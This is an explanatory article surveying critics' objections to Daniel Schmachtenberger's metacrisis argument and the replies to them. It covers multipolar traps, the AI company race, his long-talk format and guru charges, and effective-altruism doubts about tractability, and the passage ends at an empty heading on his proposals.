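# Criticism of Daniel Schmachtenberger's metacrisis approach, and the replies

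## What Schmachtenberger argues

Daniel Schmachtenberger is an American speaker and writer who argues that AI risk, ecological damage, war and other global dangers share a small set of causes. He uses the term "metacrisis" for both those causes and the dangers taken together. He has developed the idea mostly in long recorded conversations. The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis*, an overview of the term and its history, describes him as probably the idea's best-known proponent and says his interviews have drawn hundreds of thousands of views.

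Critics object that the metacrisis idea is too abstract, yields few testable proposals, and exists mainly as very long talks with a guru-like following, and that Schmachtenberger neglects the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. These objections all concern one chain of reasoning, which Schmachtenberger and Hagens (2023) go through in full in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism*, a conversation of more than three hours on Hagens's podcast. Nate Hagens left a career in finance to study energy and the economy.

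### The argument in six steps

1. Technology increases the damage that people can do. Long before industry, societies hunted species to extinction and farmed their soil to ruin, but the ruin stayed local because nobody had the power to harm the whole biosphere. Industry supplied that power slowly. The atomic bomb supplied it quickly, and Schmachtenberger puts synthetic biology and AI in the same class. Civilian uses spread the power further. Once drones are cheap enough for amateur filming, anyone who wants to fly an explosive over a power station can buy one too.

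2. Competition forces each party to adopt whatever gives an advantage. In Schmachtenberger's phrase, such a technology "becomes obligate". The same pressure works on prices. A mining company that paid the full cost of producing its copper without pollution would price itself out of the market, so "either everybody has to, or nobody can". This is a multipolar trap, a situation in which each party, acting sensibly for itself, helps to bring about a result that all would reject. Its nickname is Moloch, after a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*.

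3. The harm falls on those outside the deal. People design a product, a law or a charity to achieve a narrow goal for a limited group, and they measure success by a few numbers. The costs land on whatever the numbers leave out. Economists call these costs externalities. Nobody need intend them: an agency against world hunger whose budget depends on how many people it feeds has reason to favour fertilisers and pesticides, even where these damage topsoil and kill pollinators. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* (2024), an essay from an organisation he helped to found, uses artificial fertiliser as its main case. Its *Part I* opens with leaded petrol. In 1921 the chemist Thomas Midgley Jr. cured engine knocking with a lead additive, and a hundred years passed before the last country banned the fuel for cars.

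4. Repairing one risk alone moves the damage elsewhere. NonZeroSumJames, in *What Is the Meta-Crisis?*, retells one of Schmachtenberger's examples, in which a campaign ends elephant poaching in one region and the poachers move on to other, more endangered species. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025), from the other organisation he helped to found, makes the same point about arms control: Cold War agreements shifted the competition from the number of warheads to the missiles that deliver them. Even a clean repair would leave the other dangers in place. Preventing an AI catastrophe does nothing about an engineered pandemic or the collapse of fisheries, and Schmachtenberger concludes that a society which treats the risks singly will "only buy a tiny bit of time".

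5. The likely ends are catastrophe or authoritarian control. As long as many powers compete, the traps go on producing new dangers, and eventually one of these is fatal. A single power strong enough to suppress every danger could stop the competition. But nothing would check that power, and its errors or its corruption would spread to everyone. The more thoroughly a society guards against the first end, the closer it moves to the second.

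6. A third attractor is therefore needed. In the study of dynamical systems an attractor is a state towards which a system tends to settle. Schmachtenberger uses the word for a future that avoids both catastrophe and authoritarian control, and in August 2022 he gave the subject a two-part series on the channel Rebel Wisdom, beginning with *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 1*. Such a future would need enough global coordination to prevent disasters, together with checks and balances on whoever does the coordinating. It would also have to be stable. An arrangement that any member could profitably break would slide back to step 2.

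The fourth step depends on what Schmachtenberger calls generator functions, the underlying causes that keep producing new risks. Examples include multipolar traps and perverse economic incentives. When Hagens suggested that the root cause was the economy's compulsion to grow, Schmachtenberger said there was a deeper cause, the pursuit of narrow goals. If one party builds up a surplus to make itself more secure, its rivals become less secure by comparison and build up surpluses of their own. The first party then needs a larger surplus than it did at the start, and the whole economy grows without anyone intending it to.

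He also contrasts intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals, with wisdom, which he connects with seeing wholes and with restraint. He argues that human intelligence has grown faster than the wisdom that should guide it, because groups that restrained themselves tended to lose to groups that did not.

The Civilization Research Institute adds that some repairs work because no powerful interests oppose them. Guinea worm disease nearly disappeared after decades of simple measures like education, water filters and hygiene. No powerful industry profited from the disease, so none opposed the effort. The institute argues that reducing the gravest risks, however, generally means confronting major economic or political interests, and it finds no historical precedent for a strategy equal to that task.

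### The plough

Schmachtenberger's most detailed example of a multipolar trap is the arrival of the plough. He presents it as a thought experiment and says events did not happen exactly this way anywhere.

Schmachtenberger tells a story, with evident sympathy, about a people who refuse to use the plough. They hunt buffalo but protect the calves, believe in the animal's spirit, and expect their own bodies to feed the grass that later herds will eat. A plough needs an animal to pull it, so somebody has to castrate a bull or a buffalo and walk behind it with a whip. Given their beliefs, these people have good reasons to refuse, because they cannot hold those beliefs and beat a buffalo all day.

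People who refuse the plough have no large surplus of food. Their population grows more slowly than that of neighbours who plough, and fewer of them survive the bad years. This doesn't matter while the two peoples keep apart, but once they compete for the same land, the larger and better-fed people win, and the plough spreads with them. The outcome doesn't show which way of life was better. Schmachtenberger says the same about China's takeover of Tibet.

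An example of the trap is two peoples who would both rather live without the plough. If both refuse it, both keep the life they prefer. If only one adopts it, the other faces defeat. Each therefore has reason to adopt it whatever the other does. Once both have done so, neither is stronger relative to the other than before, and both have given up something they valued. Alexander describes the general case the same way, with relative positions ending up roughly where they began and everyone worse off in absolute terms.

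One way out is for both peoples to agree to refuse. Schmachtenberger accepts that agreement can break a trap, and gives the Sabbath as an example. If some people work seven days a week they get ahead, and the rest must follow or lose their say over their own lives. A religious law against working on one day removes that pressure, provided it binds everyone. Within a country, a government can enforce such a rule, as when it stops logging companies from felling a national forest. Countries have no comparable enforcer above them, and each must also wonder whether the other is secretly breaking the agreement. He does count nuclear deterrence as a case in which rivals held back, because each understood that winning would also mean losing.

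Schmachtenberger calls it naive to refuse new technology, and says that people who do so give up their influence over the future to those who do not. He also calls it naive to believe that technology makes everything better, which he thinks leaves out most of the harms. He describes himself as a techno-optimist, provided that something other than the present competitive system directs what people build.

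### From the plough to AI companies

Schmachtenberger sees the same structure in the race between AI companies. A developer that stops for a thorough safety analysis loses time and money, while one that concentrates on the opportunity reaches the market first, gains users and investors, and can spend part of the proceeds on lobbying over the rules. A group that studies the risks and decides not to build at all has no revenue and so little power to affect what the others do. He says that "we get all the opportunities and all the risks."

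Company law strengthens the pull. Directors have a duty to seek profit for shareholders, while limited liability protects them personally if the product does harm, so the company can, in Schmachtenberger's words, "privatize the gains, socialize the losses". Governments could intervene, but they are competing too. Each wants the economic growth and military strength that AI may bring and fears that a rival country will not regulate. Schmachtenberger describes this as "layers and layers of multipolar traps".

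Schmachtenberger's main example is the history of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI began as a nonprofit concerned about safety and about the lead held by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but it became a commercial competitor. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic, which was meant to put safety first, but Anthropic then took a large investment from Google and entered the same race. The Civilization Research Institute also tells this story and repeats a joke from the field that the fastest way to accelerate AI risk is to start a nonprofit to solve it. Its version gives larger sums for the investments in Anthropic, with 450 million dollars from Google and then billions from Amazon.

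The two companies are in the position of the people who refused the plough, except that the companies did not refuse. Their founders could reason that a powerful technology was coming anyway and that it had better be in careful hands. Schmachtenberger thinks this reasoning is part of the trap, since every competitor can believe that he is the careful one. He regards AI mainly as an accelerant of all the other dangers, because it helps any user pursue any goal, including narrow ones.

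### Other meanings of "metacrisis"

Schmachtenberger did not coin the word "metacrisis", and other writers mean different things by it. The Wider Angle traces the broad sense to a 2011 paper by David Lane and Sander van der Leeuw, who blamed the financial, energy and climate crises on the way society organises innovation. Around 2015 the word gained two more meanings. A group of philosophers that included Roy Bhaskar and Nicholas Hedlund used it for a set of connected crises with an inner side (worldviews and meaning) as well as an outer one. The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst wrote of a "meta-crisis of liberalism", meaning the failure of a worldview built on the isolated individual.

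Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who works closely with Schmachtenberger, calls the metacrisis a crisis of education in the widest sense, meaning the passing of culture from one generation to the next. Jonathan Rowson, a chess grandmaster who co-founded the organisation Perspectiva, stresses how hard it is to map the situation at all. Schmachtenberger grants that such inner factors matter, but he differs from Stein and Rowson in his emphasis on incentives and traps. He argues that a wiser culture that ignores these will lose to a less wise one, as the people without the plough did. An objection to Stein's or Rowson's version may therefore not apply to his, and vice versa.

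### The liminal web and his organisations

These writers belong to a loose network of podcasts, authors and small organisations known as the liminal web. Its members discuss the metacrisis, changes in culture, and what they call sensemaking, which means forming a sound picture of the world, alone or together. Many are also interested in Game B, a proposed cooperative social order that its advocates, chiefly Jordan Hall, contrast with today's competitive "Game A". Schmachtenberger's terms are widely used in the network. What Is Emerging's *Co-Creating the Third Attractor* (2025) credits him with bringing the term "third attractor" into use and lists Game B among a dozen or so similar visions. Not everyone who uses his terms shares his argument, and he is not responsible for everything they build on it.

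Foresight Institute's short profile, *Daniel Schmachtenberger*, names him as a founder of the Civilization Research Institute and the Consilience Project. The first is an American nonprofit that researches how to prevent civilisational risks and improve social coordination, and the second is its publication. When the Consilience Project began, Jim Rutt, an adviser to it, described it on his podcast, The Jim Rutt Show, as part journalism and part education.

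The 2026 version of the Consilience Project's *About the Project* lists Schmachtenberger under "Project Strategy" and states that new articles no longer appear on a regular schedule. *Reality Check*, dated 30 January 2025, is a recent statement of the position from the institute. The project credits its articles to the whole team and presents them as the institute's views, so readers can hold Schmachtenberger responsible for their general argument but cannot tell which sentences are his.

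## Long talks, few texts and a devoted following

The Consilience Project does not sign its articles, so anyone who wants to judge Schmachtenberger by his own words has to listen to him talk. Nathan Schneider, a professor of media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, criticised this in an essay for the Catholic publication America Magazine, which covers events up to 2023. Schneider wrote that Schmachtenberger's work is in no book, "only in hours of monologues and interviews", and that spending so many hours listening helps turn people into disciples.

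### Talk and text compared

The two parts of *In Search of the Third Attractor* come to about 40,000 words, assuming a conversational pace of about 150 words a minute. Schneider puts the first part at almost three hours, and The Consilience Project's *In Search of the Third Attractor Part 2* (2022) lasts an hour and 45 minutes. The transcript of Schmachtenberger's first conversation with the evolutionary biologist Bret Weinstein, on the DarkHorse Podcast, has about 178,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words.

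The total length of the writing is harder to estimate. In Sloww's *Consilience Project Synthesis*, a reader of The Consilience Project's whole first year of work counted 18 articles. The project's front page gives reading times of 25, 10 and 8 minutes for three of its articles. If those three are typical, the 18 together contain about 60,000 words and take a little over four hours to read. *Development in Progress*, published in July 2024, is far longer than any of them, at 125 pages, with about 32,000 words of main text and 357 notes. It would take about three and a half hours to read aloud.

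| Work | Length | Words (estimate) | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *In Search of the Third Attractor*, both parts (2022) | about 4½ hours | 40,000 | Schmachtenberger, with Rebel Wisdom |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023) | more than 3 hours | at least 27,000 | Schmachtenberger and Hagens |
| First DarkHorse conversation | 178,000 characters | 30,000 | Schmachtenberger and Weinstein |
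| Consilience Project articles, first year | 18 articles | 60,000 | the whole team |
| *Development in Progress* (2024) | 125 pages | 32,000 | the whole team |

These three conversations contain about as many words as all the writing in the table, though the count includes the other speaker's words. They are a small sample of his talks; by 2021 he had appeared three times on The Jim Rutt Show alone.

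Schneider's claim was nonetheless too strong when he wrote it, because the 18 articles already existed. *Development in Progress* has weakened it further. But none of these texts would satisfy a critic who counts only signed work.

Alex Randall, an editor at the Consilience Project, discussed the long article in *Redefining Progress*, an interview on the Denizen podcast. He described what "we" had tried to do in it and called it "more a small book". The host, Jenny Stefanotti, told listeners that it reflected Schmachtenberger's current thinking. Schmachtenberger had also discussed the article before its release, in *A Vision for Betterment*, an episode of Hagens's podcast The Great Simplification. It is therefore fair to attribute to him the article's thesis that a change counts as progress only if it deals with its own side effects.

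Schmachtenberger originally planned to put writing first. In 2021 he told The Jim Rutt Show that the team would begin with long, careful articles and later make podcasts and animations from them. He compared this to blurring a sharp photograph, which is easier than sharpening a blurred one. He preferred linked articles to "a big book" so that readers could start anywhere. He also said that the project would close after five years and publish a post-mortem, because an organisation that exists to solve a problem has an incentive never to finish.

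That didn't happen. Randall said the early articles quickly found a large audience and brought enquiries to the small institute behind them, whose staff then took on other projects. The Gurteen Knowledge Blog's *Consilience Project Beta Site* (2021) reported that the website launched in June 2021, so the five years ended in mid-2026. The Consilience Project's 2026 About page mentions neither a closure nor a post-mortem.

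### Why the form matters

It is harder for a critic to quote a claim, look up its source and ask the author to correct it when the claim is spoken rather than written. The Jim Rutt Show publishes its transcript with a warning that nobody has revised it and a request to check before quoting. The transcript mistakenly has "Jack Stein" for Zak Stein, and "oath" for "ought" where Schmachtenberger draws the philosophers' distinction between "is" and "ought".

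People are also less careful with facts when they speak. In the same conversation, Schmachtenberger said George Washington thought the federal government's first aim should be to educate every citizen in the science of government. He said he was paraphrasing, but his paraphrase changes the meaning. In his last annual message to Congress, in 1796, Washington called educating young people in the science of government a primary object of a proposed national university. Schmachtenberger then built on his own version, finding it profound that Washington had not put the rule of law or the defence of the borders first. An author who had to supply a footnote would probably have caught the mistake.

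The notes to *Development in Progress* show how writing lets a team answer objections and lets readers quickly find and report errors. The article recommends regenerative agriculture, which tries to restore soil and wildlife while producing food. In a note, the team records the critics' objection that such farming does little about carbon emissions, and replies that the benefits to health and biodiversity remain. The numbering goes wrong in the PDF edition, where the closing quotation from the naturalist John Muir is marked 236 but its source is note 357.

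Transcripts partly make up for the shortage of written texts, and Schneider concedes that software can now transcribe everything. But transcribing the talks doesn't produce a settled version of the argument, so an admirer can always answer an objection to the wording in one talk by saying that Schmachtenberger put it better in another.

### Length and loyalty

Beyond his claim about books, Schneider makes the bolder claim that long talks turn listeners into disciples. He compares Schmachtenberger and similar speakers to the nineteenth-century German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, many of whose works survive as students' notes of his lectures. In Schneider's account, listeners learn a private vocabulary and, as they do, come to see themselves as people who grasp the whole, above the quarrels and identities of everyone else. He argues that the hours they put in also keep them involved and mark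 them as trustworthy. He reports that Schmachtenberger likes to insist that understanding one idea properly takes several sessions, and adds that longer talks also carry more advertisements.

The audience is large, and some of it is admiring. Rebel Wisdom, the channel that hosted the third-attractor talks, advertised *War on Sensemaking II* by saying that its predecessor had drawn over 125,000 views in a month. Dumbo Feather's *Daniel Schmachtenberger PART 1* (2022) introduced him as "one of the most sophisticated thinkers on the planet". But views do not measure loyalty, and podcast hosts usually praise their guests.

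Schneider based his argument on the form of the talks and on students of his who admired Jordan Peterson, Joe Rogan and Lex Fridman, not on a survey of listeners. A more ordinary explanation also fits these facts, that only people who already care about the subject sit through three hours of it. Separating the two explanations would require following listeners over time to see whether those who listened most became less willing to disagree with Schmachtenberger, which none of these critics did.

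The remark about advertising applies more to the hosts than to Schmachtenberger. His conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Steering Civilization Away from Self-Destruction*, opens with a list of sponsors. He has some commercial ties too. Another podcast, Other Life, offered its listeners a discount on an eight-week Rebel Wisdom course with him among the guest teachers. The Consilience Project, though, is funded by donations and has no paywall or advertising.

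In Schneider's essay, David Fuller, who founded Rebel Wisdom and closed it in 2022, worries that people who work outside institutions depend on their audience, whose feedback becomes "a warping factor". Fuller's inside experience gives his account some weight, but he is lamenting a change in Peterson, not in Schmachtenberger.

### The guru test

*Decoding the Gurus* is a podcast in which two academics, the anthropologist Christopher Kavanagh and the psychologist Matthew Browne, critique the claims of popular online thinkers. Their episode *Making Sense about Making Sense of Sensemaking* (2022) examines a Rebel Wisdom video of two hours and 40 minutes in which Schmachtenberger, Jordan Hall and the author Jamie Wheal discuss what sensemaking is. My Podcast Data lists the episode at three hours and 37 minutes, almost an hour longer than the video.

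In their show notes the hosts complain, mostly by joking, that nobody can define "sensemaking". They compare defining it to stapling a jellyfish to a wall, and they cite Hall's view that no one can simply be told what it is. They are hardest on Hall, whom they picture riding sensemaking, as an elephant, over "poor Jamie Wheal" while Schmachtenberger inspects its ears.

The podcast has a checklist of guru traits, the Gurometer. Commentaries on it include *Nara's Commentary on the Gurometer* (Petrovič, 2022), by a former cult member. The show notes for this episode give no score for Schmachtenberger, but Kavanagh described the traits in an interview about gurus in general, Clearer Thinking's *The seductiveness of secular gurus* (2026). They include narcissism, conspiracy theories, grievance, false profundity, claims to revolutionary ideas, a show of expertise in many fields, and excessive profit.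 He considers the combination toxic but allows that single traits can be harmless. Responsible experts, he said, qualify their confidence and do not usually offer one system for understanding everything. He considers it a warning sign when someone connects a speculative theory in one field with politics, finance and history.

Schmachtenberger fits that last description closely. His work joins all of those subjects, and The Consilience Project suggests on its About page that the metacrisis may serve as "a unified theory for making sense of the world". He fits other parts of the list poorly. The project runs on donations and gives its work away, which makes it poorly suited to profiteering, and he often talks about the limits of what he knows.

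Kavanagh also warned that hours of podcasts can give listeners the illusion of expertise, because they skip the boring part of an education, the exercises that students get wrong and have to repeat. This supports a more modest version of Schneider's argument, that long talks might make listeners overconfident without turning them into disciples.

### Criticism of the circle around him

In *What's a Meta For?*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff (2022) criticizes the "sensemakers" as a group. He describes them as men who go on one another's podcasts and believe that society has lost the story it used to understand itself. He grants that many are clever and mean well, but their conversations remind him of the ones he had, stoned, in his first year at college. His serious objection is that they want to leap to a new kind of society and have no patience for gradual change, which would pay attention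 to who gets hurt on the way. His example is Neom, a planned Saudi development whose builders forced out 20,000 Bedouins.

Rushkoff doesn't name Schmachtenberger. He instead quotes Hall, who says that Game B cannot be put into any finite set of statements. Rushkoff's complaint about this doesn't apply to Schmachtenberger, who does state conditions that a third attractor would have to meet. Rushkoff also doesn't connect any of the sensemakers with the building of Neom. His question about who bears the burden of a great transition is still a fair one to put to Schmachtenberger.

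Vinay Gupta singled out Schmachtenberger, accusing him of lacking courage on race, though this criticism comes only through Schneider, who calls Gupta one of the rare non-white speakers in these circles. Schneider says Gupta met with hostility and censorship when he tried to raise race and colonialism in online discussions of Game B, and that the leading figures seemed unwilling to challenge this treatment.

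This is a charge about conduct, and Schneider gives neither a date nor the other side. On The Jim Rutt Show, Schmachtenberger named systemic racism and climate change as things people take to be the problem when they should ask what produces them. Someone who thinks racism needs confronting directly will hear this as evasion. But he treats every danger that way, including the ones he talks about most, so we can't tell from the remark whether he avoided a fight over race in particular.

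### The replies

*Decoding the Gurus* offers all its subjects a right of reply. Wheal accepted in *Guru Right to Reply with Jamie Wheal* (2022), which runs for two hours and 35 minutes. The hosts called their coverage "relatively scathing" and praised him for taking it with good grace. The three soon moved on from the video to Covid and the state of universities, and agreed on several points despite their different outlooks. Wheal is sympathetic to Schmachtenberger, whom he introduced on HomeGrown Humans as "a dear friend and colleague". His appearance shows that one member of the circle was willing to talk to its critics, but he could not reply on behalf of the other two.

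Long conversations also have advantages. Schmachtenberger argues that media companies funded by advertising do best with short, alarming items, so careful work needs a format that doesn't compete for clicks. Schneider partly agrees. He notes that much ancient philosophy, from India to Greece, took the form of dialogue or monologue, and he admires his students' appetite for long conversations, but he doubts that they will find the depth they want in "rabbit holes". A long interview also lets the other person object on the spot. Still, the six steps of Schmachtenberger's argument fit on a couple of pages, which a listener could read before deciding whether to spend three hours on the examples.

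Schmachtenberger does not appear to have answered Schneider, Rushkoff, Gupta or the two podcast hosts by name. His remarks on certainty and authority come from conversations on other subjects. On the DarkHorse Podcast, Weinstein called him a "wickedly smart, independent, first-principles thinker" and asked what it was like to think that way. Schmachtenberger replied that it mostly brings uncertainty. He said people who belong to a camp can leave hard questions to its authorities, while someone who examines the grounds of a belief keeps finding more that he doesn't know. A few minutes later he turned down the compliment, saying that he thinks in words and concepts other people invented and that "almost every idea that I believe in, I did not discover". He is optimistic that solutions exist but pessimistic about his own, and he tries to find their flaws before they fail in practice.

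Schmachtenberger told The Jim Rutt Show that people should worry when an outsider could predict their response from the group they belong to. That advice applies to his own admirers too. He defended the lack of bylines on the project's articles by saying that readers would have to deal with the content and could not attack the author. This is the closest he has come to answering the guru charge, but it fits poorly with a career of long talks, in which the speaker is much of the attraction. He also wanted some kind of following, since the project was meant to help start a movement without a centre that would continue after the project closed.

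The project did practise some of this restraint. When its team looked into the rumour that somebody had planted bricks at the 2020 George Floyd protests, it went through every news article it could find, a couple of thousand, and left some questions open.

Despite his general humility, Schmachtenberger can make sweeping claims. In the DarkHorse conversation, not long after his remarks on uncertainty, he said that "civilizations failing is the only thing that's ever happened". Weinstein qualified this, adding that most of the peoples involved outlived their political structures and that the Maya are still here.

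On *Clearer Thinking*, the host, Spencer Greenberg, brought up Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and later came to believe that vitamin C could cure almost anything. Pauling's prizes were not evidence that he was right about vitamin C, and presenting a claim badly is likewise not evidence that it is false. Whether the plough is a trap, for example, depends on what each people gains and loses by refusing it. The talks and their audience are reasons to check Schmachtenberger's claims before relying on them, but the lack of signed, annotated text makes checking slow.

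## Is the argument too abstract, and does it lead to proposals?

Much of the written criticism of the metacrisis idea comes from people in effective altruism, a movement that ranks ways of doing good by evidence and expected effect. They tend to break a large problem into smaller ones and ask what extra money or work would achieve on each. Schmachtenberger distrusts this approach because he traces much of the world's damage to the pursuit of narrow goals and a few metrics, so the two sides disagree about method before they discuss any particular risk.

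### What counts as an immature culture

Sympathisers often shorten Schmachtenberger's argument to the claim that technology has increased people's capacity to destroy themselves, and their culture is too immature to keep that capacity in check. Culture here means people's shared assumptions, symbols, values and ways of making sense of things.

Critics mostly accept the claim about technology and attack the one about culture. "Culture" covers very different things, which can't all matter equally. A society's values probably affect its survival more than its symbols do. Defenders also change the word's meaning. They blame deep, barely conscious assumptions for the danger, but point to slang and internet jokes to show that culture can change quickly.

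The appeal to history has a similar problem. Sympathisers say that this civilisation will fall because every earlier one did. But if very different cultures all fell, changing the culture looks like a poor remedy. If culture decides the outcome, the fall of Rome is weak evidence about a society with a different culture. A defender could answer that all those societies shared one flaw, such as an inability to restrain competition. This is close to Schmachtenberger's own view, but he would have to show that each society had that flaw and fell because of it.

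Some sympathisers question the critics' standards. They agree that economic growth has come with longer lives, but say that wellbeing also includes community and meaning, which are hard to measure, and that personal experience is evidence too. That may be true, but doubts about a measure don't establish the opposite conclusion. Defenders still have to say which part of culture raises which risk.

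Schmachtenberger is less exposed to this objection, since he puts more weight on incentives than on culture. The Consilience Project's *Development in Progress* also gives "immature" a fairly definite meaning, calling progress immature until it deals with its side effects "as far as reasonably possible". A regulator could apply that standard to leaded petrol, although "reasonably" leaves much open to argument. The article also traces immature progress to desires that arise from disconnection and unmet childhood needs. It is hard to see how an outsider would show that a chemist had such motives, or that better ones would have kept lead out of petrol.

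### Have countries already solved problems like these?

Critics also point to successes in global coordination. Countries agreed to stop making CFCs, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that were destroying the ozone layer. They also banned chemical weapons and limited the spread of nuclear ones. If global coordination often works when it has to, it makes sense to strengthen the institutions that achieved it.

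The Civilization Research Institute replies that the effort to phase out CFCs succeeded only when it suited DuPont, the main manufacturer. DuPont resisted for decades, although CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue. It accepted a transition once it had patented replacements that the ban did not cover. Those replacements still damaged the ozone layer, though less, and the next generation did not damage it but warmed the atmosphere.

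This explains well why the agreement was difficult, but it doesn't show that the agreement failed. The ozone layer is recovering. CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases, and the one most common in refrigerators traps several times as much heat per kilogram as the compound that replaced it. In 2016 governments agreed to phase down the newer gases too. They dealt with one problem, found a side effect and began dealing with that, which is roughly what *Development in Progress* recommends.

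The institute's case on nuclear weapons is weaker. It calls today's arsenal thousands of times deadlier than the one at the start of the Cold War, but at that point the United States had perhaps a dozen bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Since the mid-1980s the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 to about 12,000. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The institute is right that missiles have become faster and more accurate, and that more countries have the bomb than in Kennedy's day, but none of this shows that the treaties achieved nothing.

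The larger difficulty is that the institute judges a reform by all its later effects, however indirect. Its list of harmful solutions includes the founding of the United Nations and hormonal birth control, which it connects with divorce and "toxic pick-up culture". Every large reform has consequences that somebody can call harmful, so no success could count against its thesis unless the institute also estimated what would have happened without the reform. It makes a similar choice with poverty, noting that about as many people are extremely poor as in 1800. The world's population has grown from about one billion to more than eight billion since then, so the share who are extremely poor has fallen greatly.

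The institute accepts some successes. It calls the abolition of American slavery a legitimate and significant success, while stressing that it took a war and that forced labour continued under other names. It also credits the promotion of condoms against HIV and many local projects against crime and homelessness. It claims that nobody has beaten a major vested interest at the scale the gravest risks require, which is a narrower claim than the one about culture and easier to check.

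### Small repairs and connected failures

A critic can ask for a proposal that names a problem, offers a solution with a clear mechanism, and includes some way to tell whether it is working. Approval voting, for example, lets voters mark as many candidates as they like, so they can support a minor candidate without abandoning a major one. A city can adopt it, hold an election and look at the ballots. By comparison, a call to rethink what people mean by money is hard to act on or evaluate.

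Defenders answer that fixing problems one at a time overlooks how climate, food, trade and government depend on one another, so that strain on one can weaken the rest. A programme might save people from one disease, only for them to die in a famine it did nothing to prevent. On this view, a better voting system is worth having but does little good if the systems that keep people alive are failing.

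This reply does not remove the need for feedback. If two failures are connected, repairing one should visibly affect the other, and researchers can look for that effect. For example, the Consilience Project cites research connecting lead with heart disease, lower intelligence and violence, so removing lead should help with all three.

Lead also counts against the view that isolated repairs fail. Countries removed it from car fuel by banning one chemical, without first having to replace the market economy or mature as cultures. The ban took far too long, and the companies that profited from the additive had a strong incentive to delay it. Even so, The Consilience Project grants that the harm from leaded petrol, thalidomide and asbestos would have been far worse without regulation.

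### Five problems and one cure

Another objection is that a single solution to five problems seems less likely to exist than five separate solutions, because it has to work for all five problems.

Suppose that humanity faces five dangers, that the remedy for each has a 50 per cent chance of working, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all five work is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32, about 3 per cent. The chances multiply in the same way for a grand plan that has to fix each danger separately.

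The calculation is different if one cause drives all five dangers and removing it would end them all, because only one remedy then has to work. A remedy with a 20 per cent chance of success would give a 20 per cent chance of escaping all five. In a middle case, a shared factor such as trust between rival governments would end none of the dangers by itself but would make each separate remedy more likely to work.

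| Assumption (figures invented for illustration) | Chance of solving all five | Average number solved |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate remedies, 50% each | 3% | 2.5 |
| One remedy made certain, the other four at 50% | 6% | 3 |
| A shared factor raises all five to 70% | 17% | 3.5 |
| One common cause, with a 20% chance of removing it | 20% | 1 |

The last two columns favour different strategies. Attacking the common cause gives the best chance of solving every problem but usually solves none, whereas separate remedies solve half of them on average and rarely all. Schmachtenberger's preference for attacking the common cause therefore depends on his belief that any one of the remaining dangers could be fatal. If most of them would be terrible but survivable, separate remedies look better.

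It also matters whether the dangers have a common cause. Schmachtenberger shows convincingly that many of them are multipolar traps, but two problems can have the same form without having the same cause. Overfishing and the AI race are both multipolar traps, yet a treaty on AI would not reduce overfishing, because the two problems involve different parties, different reasons for competing, and different bodies that could enforce a limit.

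The comparison with medicine supports both sides. Learning that germs cause many diseases did not produce one drug for all of them, but it did lead to clean water and handwashing, which reduced many of them at once. The equivalent for Schmachtenberger would be a change that measurably reduced several unrelated risks in the same place. Evidence of such a change would strengthen his case more than another example of a trap.

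### Scale, neglect and progress

Effective altruists often choose between problems by asking how large each is, how few people work on it, and how much progress extra effort would make (its tractability). In one sympathetic scoring, the metacrisis gets 10 out of 10 for scale and 9 for neglectedness, but only 2 for tractability. In principle the three factors multiply, so even an enormous problem is a poor choice if extra effort would achieve almost nothing.

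The tractability score of 2 is a guess. Critics reply that nobody can score the tractability of a problem that the people studying it are still trying to define. They contrast the metacrisis with wild animal suffering, which sounds equally hopeless but includes specific tasks. For example, governments have cleared the screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat living animals, from large areas by releasing sterile flies, although it can return.

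Some people are trying to combine the two movements. According to *What is integral altruism?*, the methods of effective altruism are powerful but incomplete, and the movement should learn from groups that emphasise wisdom. In a funding appeal, Integral Altruism concedes that the metacrisis side "could benefit from more agency or rigor". It reports an online community of about 300, two retreats and regular meetings in London. These figures measure interest and activity, and are not yet evidence that any risk has fallen.

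At least one sympathiser grants that the metacrisis movement has no wins yet by effective altruism's standards, because it is mostly still diagnosing the problem. Current efforts include "antidebates" run by Perspectiva, which are meant to help groups reason better together, and communities where the organisation Life Itself hopes to start a change of culture. Critics are wary of any plan that needs large parts of society to behave differently. They note that animal campaigners have achieved more by getting companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens than by persuading shoppers one at a time.

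Sympathisers answer that AI safety also depends on many efforts adding up, from technical research to law, and that nobody expects one group to succeed alone. The comparison is partly fair, but AI safety researchers can usually show whether a method worked on a particular model, even if its effect on the larger danger remains uncertain. The antidebates would need some similar result, such as better forecasts from participants.

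### Old ideas and missing stages

Some readers see the metacrisis as a new name for familiar complaints. Anarchists and critics of capitalism have long argued that systems of power produce results nobody wants, and economists have studied collective action problems for decades. The Consilience Project's *Technology is Not Values Neutral* acknowledges debts to the historian Lewis Mumford and the philosopher Langdon Winner, and says that others had already proposed designing technology around values.

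Sympathisers often excuse the lack of results by calling the field young. If people have worked on the same problems under other names for generations, the ideas may still be right, but this excuse is less persuasive, and the earlier successes and failures should be part of the evidence.

Steve McIntosh, a philosopher who believes that cultures develop in stages, makes nearly the opposite complaint, according to an interviewer's account in Manifest Nirvana's *Reflections after my Conversation with Steve McIntosh*. McIntosh treats modernity as a thesis and progressive postmodernism, with its attacks on modern institutions, as the antithesis. He thinks a better culture would have to combine the two, and that Schmachtenberger's third attractor skips the antithesis.

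*Technology is Not Values Neutral* provides some support for this, since it presents postmodernism mainly as a scepticism about values that leads engineers to ignore the effects of what they build. McIntosh would want the paper to credit what that scepticism achieved. But his objection matters only to someone who already accepts that cultures pass through fixed stages, a claim at least as hard to test as Schmachtenberger's. It also doesn't address the problem of incentives, because two countries could both complete every stage and still fear each other's weapons. McIntosh admits that the culture he hoped for largely failed to take off in the early 2000s.

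### What Schmachtenberger proposes

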